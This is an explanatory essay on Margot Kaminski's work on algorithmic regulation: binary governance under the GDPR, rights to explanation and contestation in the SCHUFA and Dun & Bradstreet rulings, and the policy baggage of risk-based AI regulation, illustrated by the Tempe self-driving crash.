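# Margot Kaminski on risk-based AI regulation and "binary governance"

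## The GDPR as a model of two-part regulation

Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado who writes about privacy and artificial intelligence. Kaminski argues that decisions made by algorithms need two kinds of regulation at once, and that more recent AI laws rely too heavily on one of them.

The first argument grew out of a disagreement among legal scholars. By 2019 lenders and employers in the United States were using algorithms to decide who got credit and who was hired or fired, and few laws there restricted this use. Some scholars wanted rights for the person affected, such as notice, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision before a human. Others wanted oversight of the whole system through testing, audits and expert review, and doubted that a lone borrower or job applicant could achieve much. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argued for combining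 individual due process rights with system-wide regulation that public bodies and companies carry out together. The title is Kaminski's name for this combination.

Lawyers often sort such tools by when they apply. Ex ante regulation, such as testing or licensing, applies before anyone is harmed, while ex post regulation, such as a lawsuit or an order to pay compensation, applies afterwards. Oversight of a system is mostly ex ante and individual rights are mostly ex post, but there are exceptions to both. A regulator can audit a system that has been running for years, and a person can have a right to notice before a decision takes effect.

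Kaminski's working example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which took effect in 2018. It binds companies and public bodies, including foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. They need a legal ground for using someone's data and must be able to show that they comply. People can see and correct the data about them, and Articles 13 to 15 and 22 add rights that concern automated decisions. Independent data protection authorities in each country enforce the law, and for the most serious breaches they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR put these authorities at the centre of what the European Commission's *Data protection rules as a trust-enabler in the EU and beyond* (2019) called a new governance structure.

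Much of the legal literature of the time focused on whether the GDPR gave individuals a right to an explanation. Kaminski thought the rules on how companies manage themselves and who oversees them mattered as much.

### Three reasons to regulate

*Binary Governance* starts with the question of why to regulate algorithmic decisions. Kaminski attributes much of the subject's difficulty to the fact that "we cannot agree on why to regulate," in a passage reproduced in the open database Wikibase Personal data.

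The dominant reason for regulating algorithms is instrumental. Algorithms make mistakes and can build old patterns of discrimination into new decisions, so the law should prevent those results. This reason leads fairly directly to system-wide tools such as technical requirements before launch, audits, and oversight boards.

Kaminski separates three versions of the dignitary concern, which is about respect for persons. The first, largely European, is that a machine's decision about a person treats that person as an object, however well the decision turns out. The second, which has wider appeal, is that an algorithm that sorts people by their statistical resemblance to others may never treat anyone as an individual. The third, more familiar to Americans, is about autonomy. People who never see a job advertisement because of how they were profiled have lost a choice without knowing it, and secret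 profiling also makes manipulation easier. Kaminski traces much of the anger at Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that targeted American voters before the 2016 election, to the worry about manipulation.

Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and they are closely related to the rule of law. An accurate decision can still rest on a factor that should not count, or leave out one that should. Kaminski gives the example of a driver speeding to the hospital. A police officer can see that the usual rule fits badly and take the emergency into account, while a machine may have no way to identify the emergency as relevant.

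Finding bias requires comparing how a system treats many people, so someone has to examine the whole system. Respect and justification, however, are owed to the individual. A regulator can learn something about an algorithm from a satisfactory audit, but a person the algorithm rejected has still received no reason and had no hearing. Kaminski therefore holds that only individual rights can fully answer the dignitary and justificatory concerns, and that no single approach can answer these as well as the concern about bias.

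The pairing has an older model in American administrative law, which Danielle Citron described in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Agencies make general rules in public proceedings with broad participation, and they decide individual cases after notice and a hearing. Each procedure makes up for the limits of the other. Citron objected that automated systems merge rulemaking with individual decisions, since the same code sets the rule and applies it. Kaminski's proposal can be read as an attempt to separate them again, this time for private companies as well as the state.

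### A dismissed driver

A hypothetical case illustrates the division of labour. A parcel company with 10,000 drivers lets a program dismiss those whose performance scores fall below a line. A careful manager with the full files would have agreed with 380 of the 400 dismissals it makes in one year, so 95% of them are correct. One of the other 20 drivers made fewer deliveries for six weeks because the depot kept loading the van late. The driver's dismissal email gives no reason and no address for a reply.

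System-wide regulation can help substantially here. Testing before launch might reveal that the program confuses slow drivers with slow depots, and an audit could compare error rates by sex or age. These measures might cut the 20 wrongful dismissals to 10 the following year. But the program could also pass the audit with 95% accuracy and equal error rates, and the driver would still be out of work without anyone having heard about the late van. Even if the audit led to a repair, only next year's drivers would benefit.

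Individual rights, by contrast, help the driver challenge a single dismissal. Given a reason, such as "low delivery count", the driver can point to the depot's records, and a human reviewer can reverse the decision. But without the other 399 files, the driver can't find out whether the program marks down everyone on rural routes, or whether most of those drivers are over fifty. The company can also correct this one dismissal without changing the scoring.

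The 380 have no complaint on instrumental grounds. But the program might give weight to how far a driver lives from the depot, because distance predicts lateness. However accurate the prediction is, it remains a fair question whether a company should dismiss people for where they live.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right. There are 20 such cases among the 10,000 drivers. A related position, which Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, is that most principles people cite in favour of human decision-makers really support a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. If that is correct, the case for rights depends on how many errors they catch, and a good audit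 might catch more. On Kaminski's premises, all 400 dismissed drivers are owed a reason, whether or not their dismissals were correct. The disagreement is therefore about whether dignity and justification matter apart from their effect on error, and Cox's article suggests that scholars have not settled it.

### How the GDPR shares out the work

For the system-wide half of the model, Kaminski turns to collaborative governance, in which public bodies set goals and supervise while companies work out much of the detail. This approach is attractive for practical reasons: companies know their own systems, the technology changes faster than legislation, and a regulator could never write a rule for every algorithm. In Kaminski's account, collaborative governance at its best changes how a company makes decisions internally while still putting the public interest first.

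South Africa's data protection law relies more on direct commands than the GDPR does, and even its codes of conduct are closer to orders. Victoria Bronstein, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, calls the lack of collaborative mechanisms a missed opportunity to build a culture of data protection. She also points out that the regulator has to grant many of the exemptions and approvals itself.

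The GDPR leaves much more to companies. It sets broad duties, such as using data fairly, and companies decide what those duties mean for a particular system. Industry associations can draft codes of conduct for a regulator to approve. A company can also apply for a certificate that its data processing meets the law's standards, though the certificate does not relieve it of legal responsibility. Authorities can demand information, order changes, ban a use of data and impose fines, and without these powers the arrangement would be hard to tell from self-regulation.

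The data protection impact assessment, under Article 35, shows the method most clearly. Before a company starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must write down what it plans to do and why, judge whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to them and choose measures to reduce those risks. This applies to the parcel company because the article expressly covers systematic automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people. If the risk stays high despite the measures, the company must consult the regulator before it begins. The process is meant to continue for as long as the system is in use, so the company must review the assessment if the risk changes, perhaps because it retrains the program on new data.

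The results of that cycle depend heavily on who takes part in it. Suppose the parcel company has to decide what "fair" means. It could mean equal error rates for different groups, equal dismissal rates, or that every dismissal must rest on the driver's own conduct. These definitions can conflict, and nothing stops the company from picking the one its program already satisfies. Kaminski fears that companies will define fairness in their own interest and that nobody outside will notice. *Binary Governance* proposes a second level of oversight, so that outsiders can examine both the algorithm and the process the company uses to make its own rules for it.

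An impact assessment should be a three-way conversation between the company, the regulator and outsiders such as affected people or civil society groups, but Kaminski finds that under the GDPR companies use it mostly internally or, at most, with regulators. The law does not require them to publish it. Kaminski regards the exclusion of outsiders as a design flaw that threatens the regime's substance and legitimacy, and suggests that it may partly reflect the weakness of civil society in the EU. Freedom of information requests might bring some assessments to light, but they are not a reliable means of disclosure.

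### Where the two halves meet

The impact assessment, a tool of system-wide oversight, can also support individual rights. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021), Kaminski and the data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri examine how the GDPR's individual rights and its system-wide governance interact, a question they believe legal scholars had largely left unexplored. They propose that companies use the assessment to prepare "multi-layered explanations" and treat it as one of the safeguards that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The Institute for the Future of Work, in *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, summarises the layers as general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and a legal justification of the individual decision.

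In the general layer, the parcel company would tell all drivers what data the program uses and for what purpose. In the group layer, it might show how the program scores drivers on rural routes. In the individual layer, it would give the dismissed driver the grounds for the dismissal and its reason for considering them lawful. The group layer is the main addition, because it gives the driver some of what the other 399 files would have shown. The process is also circular, since if several drivers complain about late vans, the company can use those complaints in its next assessment. The proposal depends on the company writing an honest assessment, and Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that these assessments have shortcomings.

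The two halves can also interfere with each other, as Kaminski says from the start. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, warn that when a law lets technical experts examine a system only if they sign nondisclosure agreements, it may favour expert oversight at the expense of what affected people learn. The driver's case could produce another conflict. Collaboration works best when a company speaks frankly to its regulator, but a company that expects dismissed drivers to use its admissions in their claims has a reason to admit less. Companies also fill in the detail of individual rights, so the firm that dismissed the driver is the first to define what counts as an adequate explanation.

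In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski argues that when public accountability is missing, individual rights have to serve more than the person who invokes them. They also become one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what a company is doing, and so can give the collaborative regime some of the legitimacy it lacks. A journalist or a union could collect the explanations that hundreds of drivers receive and work out the pattern. Personal stories may also move the public more than an agency's statistics do, and they can lead to bad publicity, lost customers or new policy.

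Linking individual disclosures into a picture of the whole system takes money, time and coordination, and Kaminski leaves open whether the GDPR's rights will yield enough material for it. Later evidence gives some cause for doubt. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which found that people who complain to such authorities are mostly men with a good education, income and social position. If the people who use explanation rights are similar, a picture assembled from their cases will leave out many of those whom an algorithm is most likely to harm.

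### Outsiders, and the problem of paper compliance

The 2025 article is largely an attempt to include the missing third party, the people affected. Article 35(9) of the GDPR already tells companies to seek the views of these people or their representatives during an impact assessment, "where appropriate". But official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough, which Kaminski and Malgieri call "wholly disappointing and inadequate". They want regulators to spell out how consultation should work. They draw on a distinction by the Danish Institute for Human Rights between collecting information from people, which is all a survey does, and letting them take part in the decision.

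Kaminski and Malgieri also look at local experiments in the United States. In Seattle, a working group of seven advises the city on police surveillance technology, and at least five members must represent organisations that protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. This rule specifies who must take part much more firmly than the GDPR does. But such boards usually only advise and often lack resources, and Kaminski and Malgieri concede that some may be little more than a show of participation. They propose going further by giving groups a right to contest an AI system already in use, with consequences for its design or continued use. They don't expect participation to work alone, and combine it with audits, active regulators and individual rights so that one can make up for the failure of another.

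In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), law professor Ari Waldman challenges privacy law's reliance on both individual rights and internal compliance, which are roughly the two halves of the GDPR. Waldman argues there and in earlier work that such laws produce symbols of compliance. A vague duty leads a company to appoint a privacy officer, adopt a policy and fill in an assessment. Over time, regulators and courts come to accept the paperwork as proof that the company has met the duty, while the company's use of data changes little.

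Kaminski agrees with much of this diagnosis. *Binary Governance* says that collaborative regulation will fail without some form of accountability to the public and to affected people. In 2025, Kaminski and Malgieri wrote that asking companies to partly regulate themselves creates an obvious potential for capture, where the rules end up serving the industry. Kaminski and Waldman disagree about the remedy. Kaminski would keep the structure and add outsiders who can check it. Waldman's argument suggests that companies can reduce the outsiders' role to a formality too, and the survey that satisfies Article 35(9) is a fairly good example.

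Andrew Selbst, another law professor, takes a position between them in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to make impact assessments less effective at getting firms to reduce harm, at least in the short term. But assessments have a second purpose, creating records that policymakers can learn from, which does not require full compliance. This only partly answers Waldman, because policymakers learn very little from records that stay inside the company. The GDPR as written lets the company decide whether to publish its assessment and lets it substitute a survey for consultation, so Waldman's criticism seems right on those two points. Kaminski's answer would require changing the law, or at least the guidelines, so that a drivers' union could read the parcel company's assessment and make the company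 reopen it.

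## The GDPR right to explanation and the right to contest a decision

The GDPR's individual rights caused a more heated debate than its rules on company governance, mostly about whether the right to explanation existed at all. The debate arose because the relevant provisions are spread across several articles and the preamble, and their wording doesn't quite match.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. A law that authorises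 automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Articles 13 to 15 each require a company that makes Article 22 decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks to see what the company holds.

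The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals aren't binding by themselves. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The legislators may have taken this right for granted, or they may have deliberately kept it out of the binding text.

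### Whether the right exists

Before the GDPR took effect, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that legislators had deliberately left out such a right, since an earlier draft had contained it. Their argument relies on a distinction between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. For example, a company that uses credit scoring can tell people before they apply what types of data the system considers and that the score may affect their interest rate. It can tell an applicant which of her data counted, and how heavily, only after the system has scored her. Wachter and colleagues read Articles 13 to 15 as guaranteeing only the general explanation, which they called a "right to be informed".

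They also thought the right would apply to few decisions even if Recital 71 were binding, because Article 22 is limited to solely automated decisions with significant effects. They found it unclear whether Article 22 bans such decisions or gives people a right to object, which would let a company keep making them until somebody complained.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They argued that the information provided should at least enable people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. A general description of a scoring system would often not be enough, because an applicant needs to know what counted against her to contest the decision.

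Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, reads the GDPR's articles together with its recitals and the official guidelines on automated decisions. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, endorse this method, though they disagree with much else in the debate. This method helps companies learn their duties, because the data protection authorities that wrote the guidelines also enforce the law.

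Kaminski reads the GDPR as granting a right to explanation whose content depends on its purpose. A person must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision. In a 2018 review for the online law journal Jotwell, Kaminski noted that the latest guidelines seemed to support scholars who derived the right from the need to understand and contest decisions. Giving a loan applicant the source code would not meet this standard, nor would telling them that "various factors" played a part.

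Kaminski's larger complaint was that the debate over the right to explanation had drawn attention away from the rest of the GDPR's rules on algorithms. An American reader could easily have concluded that, without such a right, European law did not regulate algorithms.

### Whether it helps

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation would do much good even if it existed. They found the law restrictive and unclear about when anyone could invoke the right. They also warned that the explanations computer scientists can produce for machine learning may not be the "meaningful information" that lawyers have in mind. Their greatest worry was a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations and wrongly believe they have some control over the system. Individuals must still find flaws and act on them, though they usually have the least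 time and expertise of anyone involved.

They did see promise in explanations built around one person's case, which might cover what would have changed the result, what other people in the same category have in common, or how certain the result was. But they put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification, and the rights to have data erased or moved to another company.

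Kaminski's review praised this wider toolkit and called the dismissal of individual transparency "almost offhand". Edwards and Veale's preferred regime needs outside scrutiny too, and giving people reasons matters for dignity and legitimacy, as *Binary Governance* also argues. Kaminski did not claim that individuals could govern algorithms on their own, and asked whether they would use their rights at all. The answer to the burden on individuals is to pair their rights with duties that apply to the whole system, whether or not anyone complains.

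Gillis and Simons take the objection further. They consider an institution accountable when it must justify its choices to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A technical explanation of a model shows what the rules are, but not why the company chose them. Gillis and Simons want companies to justify themselves to regulators with the necessary information and powers, not only to "isolated, rights-bearing individuals". Their argument is persuasive for design choices, such as what a lender is trying to predict, but less so for a single error like the parcel driver's late van, which an audit can miss.

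### From explanation to contestation

If an explanation is mainly useful for contesting a decision, the right to contest deserves at least as much attention as the right to explanation. It had received much less when Kaminski and Jennifer Urban published *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time focused on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argued that the United States should add an individual right to contest, modelled on due process and adapted to automated decisions, including those of private companies.

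They defend the right to contest because it serves the values behind due process as well as because it catches mistakes. If the parcel company marks down a driver for living far from the depot, the driver could use the right to argue that distance shouldn't count, even if it predicts lateness. The driver may lose, but will have taken part in the decision, and the company will have had to defend its reasons.

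Human review of contested decisions reduces the savings that made automation attractive, and reviewers may trust the machine too much to overturn it. Much therefore depends on how the right to contest is designed. Kaminski and Urban analyse designs along two axes. The first runs from precise rules, with fixed steps and deadlines, to broad standards that leave the company to work out a process. The second runs from pure procedure to substantive rights, which give a challenger legal grounds on which they are entitled to win. Combining the axes gives four archetypes, which Kaminski and Urban offer as a basis for designing such rights.

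They compare four existing systems. The American Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders dispute charges. It defines billing errors, sets deadlines, and stops the card issuer from collecting the disputed amount during its investigation. American copyright law also has detailed steps for taking material off a website and putting it back, but the website doesn't have to decide who is right about the copyright. The EU's "right to be forgotten" gives people a substantive claim to have search results about them removed, and leaves the search engine to weigh that claim against the public's interest in the information.

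The GDPR's right to contest is the least detailed of the four. Article 22 does not specify who should hear the challenge, what evidence the person may see, or what would make the challenge succeed. When Kaminski and Urban wrote, regulators had provided little meaningful guidance on these points. A company could plausibly claim to comply by having an employee reread the file and confirm the result. The law on billing disputes is much more specific, even though it applies to private companies that handle a huge number of small cases.

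### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) noted that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks and other clients with scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

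If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain its decision and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have made a "decision" under the GDPR. The CJEU (2023) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

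The CJEU also resolved the ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had found in Article 22. It held that the article is a prohibition in principle, and that a company can breach it even if nobody objects. It left the German court to decide whether a national statute provided a valid exception.

This answers part of Edwards and Veale's complaint about scope, because companies can no longer escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the rejection. However, whether the ruling applies depends on how the lender uses the score. A bank whose staff actually weigh it against an applicant's income and savings might fall outside the ruling, and the court did not specify how much reliance on the score is too much. The EU AI Act has its own right to explanation, which also covers some decisions involving a human.

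Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro contract

The dispute over explanation reached the same court in a case about an Austrian phone contract. A mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

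CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming a trade secret, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The court's decision was final, but when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying that the agency had already done its duty, although the agency had provided nothing new since the judgment.

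CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. CK had reason to check, because the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for poor credit standing.

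The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The right covers both how the automated process works and the result it produced for the person. Its main purpose is to let people use their Article 22 rights to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

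The agency therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if the system is complex, in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If she learned that she would have passed with a different address, she could dispute the address or argue that it shouldn't count. The agency must also explain the difference between the favourable score it sent her and the unfavourable one that led to the refusal.

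The CJEU held that whether trade secrets limit a person's right to an explanation must be decided case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

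Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right to explanation. The claim that no such right exists now seems hard to defend for decisions under Article 22. The judges found the right in Article 15, where Selbst and Powles had looked, and, like Kaminski, read the articles together with Recital 71 and the official guidelines. Wachter and colleagues were still right that the scope is narrow, since the ruling concerns only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects.

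The case also gives Edwards and Veale some support. The ruling came more than five years after CK had won a final judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €120 a year. CK also may not be able to verify the explanation herself, since other people's scores may be disclosed only to a court or regulator. This fits Kaminski's model fairly well, because CK's complaint started the process and a public body can examine what she can't see. But the data protection authority had sided with her from the beginning, and she still did not get an explanation.

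### The Digital Omnibus

These rulings interpret a text that the EU may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would remove one of the better arguments against the exception, namely that automation is rarely "necessary" for a contract.

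The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text. In mid-November the GDPR changes were still only planned, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

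Changes to other articles could matter as much. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used data access requests to defend their rights at work, and CK's right to an explanation is part of the same right of access.

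## What changes when harm is treated as risk

CK went to court over a refusal that had already happened. Lawmakers drafting rules for AI have mostly stepped in earlier, telling companies to reduce the chance that a system will harm someone. In her 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that treating a harm as a risk is a choice with consequences. Lawmakers who make this choice borrow tools from fields such as environmental law and product safety, along with those fields' assumptions and known problems, which Kaminski calls "policy baggage".

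### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first documented case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board found that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

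On this view, one person's negligence caused one death. Prosecutors treated the crash that way and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash. Neither side disclosed the terms, according to Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018).

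The crash looks different when treated as a system failure. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators met them routinely. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay because the company worried about false alarms. Vasquez got a warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

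Some of the causes went back months. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, a problem called automation complacency. Uber fired operators it caught using their phones but, as Kaminski points out, did not shorten their shifts.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it took control. Kaminski presumes Uber wanted to avoid false alarms here too, but both companies told the NTSB that the braking was switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact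 speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Looking at the whole system led to fixes that convicting Vasquez could not have produced. Uber put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's braking on and changed the software so that it kept a record of where an object had been.

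Kaminski considers this second description more accurate in many ways. But anyone who asks how to make such crashes rarer has already accepted that self-driving cars will be on the road and will kill some people. They may kill fewer than the 38,000 or more people who die each year in American crashes with human drivers, but the deaths will be of a different kind and result from different flaws.

### A hiring tool and a health algorithm

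In 2014 Amazon built a program to find promising job applicants and trained it on ten years of résumés, a period in which most successful applicants were men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of women's colleges, and Amazon decided not to use it. If a company used such a program, a rejected woman could sue for discrimination. A regulator concerned with risk would want the company to test the training data and compare results by sex before rejecting anyone. The regulator would not have to decide whether the employer or the software's developer was at fault, but would probably assume that some version of the program should be used.

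The health case involved an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that it used patients' predicted costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were, which cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. The researchers recommended choosing a better outcome to predict and did not call for hospitals to stop using the algorithm.

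### How a risk differs from a harm

A harm has usually already happened to a particular person, while a risk lies in the future and is normally measured across a population. The difference matters in American law because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a mere risk of future harm does not entitle someone to sue for damages. Lawyers often call something a risk when they can't easily trace the injury to one responsible party, as with pollution from many factories. The idea of risk also developed alongside insurance and statistics, so people strongly associate it with numbers.

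Risk also suggests choice. People take a risk to gain some benefit, whereas they try to avoid a danger. Kaminski means a choice that society makes, and the person who suffers may have had no part in it. Arizona's governor had allowed tests of self-driving cars through an executive order that did not require companies to apply. Herzberg bore that risk, while Uber stood to gain most of the benefit.

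In its mathematical form, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss:

risk = probability × loss

Suppose the parcel company from the earlier example has audited its program and now dismisses 390 drivers a year, ten of them wrongly. If a wrongful dismissal costs a driver €6,000 in pay, the risk is 10/390 × €6,000, or about €154 per dismissal and €60,000 a year in total. Giving every dismissed driver a reason and a hearing would cost €200 per driver, or €78,000 a year. Even if the hearings caught all ten mistakes, they would cost €18,000 more than they saved, so they would fail a cost-benefit test.

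The test leaves out what a reason and a hearing are worth to the drivers apart from the money, so in practice it counts that value as zero. If the value were more than about €46 each, the hearings would pass. There is no agreed way to determine whether the figure should be €46 or €4,000, or whether anyone should put a price on it at all.

### The case for prevention

Kaminski has argued for several of the tools of risk regulation, and the 2023 article presents the case for them sympathetically. Lawsuits over AI are hard to win. A rejected applicant would have to find out what the program did, prove that it caused the rejection and pay for expert witnesses, and the developer might plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen the result. The harms are also often small and spread across many people. A Black patient whom the health algorithm passed over would probably never have known. Kaminski's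 summary in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that AI harms tend to be systemic and occur at scale. Preventing them through better design protects people who would never sue and avoids injuries that money can't repair.

Companies may have little reason to do this on their own. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI developers face pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

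The law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum offer a recent defence in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. A ban on using race as an input, for example, won't stop a model from learning to discriminate through postcodes. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires each company to assess and manage the risks of its own systems, much as the GDPR's impact assessment does. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states with laws requiring prevention plans, and less foodborne illness after a similar rule for food producers.

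They also discuss the Tempe crash, and suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked Uber for more testing at night. The accident report doesn't support that remedy very well, since the street was lit and the sensors detected Herzberg in time. But a reviewer who asked how the software handled jaywalkers might well have found the relevant flaw.

### The policy baggage

Kaminski's first concern is that regulators try to fix a technology without asking whether people should use it at all. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls this techno-correctionist. One of Kaminski's examples is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of opioid overdose. Similar screening has flagged cancer patients as "doctor shoppers" because they see several specialists. Doctors formally make the final decision, but most states require them to consult such databases or screening tools, and they risk losing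 their licences if they don't. Few people propose ending these programmes, although Kaminski cites research that found no scientific indication that they reduce overdose deaths.

Correcting a system is sometimes the right response. Predicting which patients need more care is a reasonable aim, and a better measure of need would help the people the health algorithm missed. Risk regulation can also be strict: a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The objection is strongest against the lighter version lawmakers have chosen for AI, which relies on companies to assess themselves. Amazon did consider whether to use its hiring tool, and it alone decided not to.

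Harms that are hard to measure raise a different problem, because a regulator can set a limit for a chemical in drinking water much more easily than one for unfairness or loss of autonomy. Alessandro Mantelero, whose book *Beyond Data* (2022) Kaminski cites, argues that risk regulation can and should protect human rights. Assessments can be qualitative, so an assessor could describe an injury to dignity in words and recommend against a system on that ground. Kaminski accepts that human rights impact assessments are in some ways a good model because they already deal with contested harms.

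Coglianese and Crum go further, arguing that management-based regulation is most valuable where harms are ill-defined, because it can force companies to define them. Their evidence for this claim is weaker, because researchers can count cases of food poisoning before and after a rule but can't as easily count ill-defined harms such as unfairness. Leaving companies to define fairness also has the same weakness here as under the GDPR.

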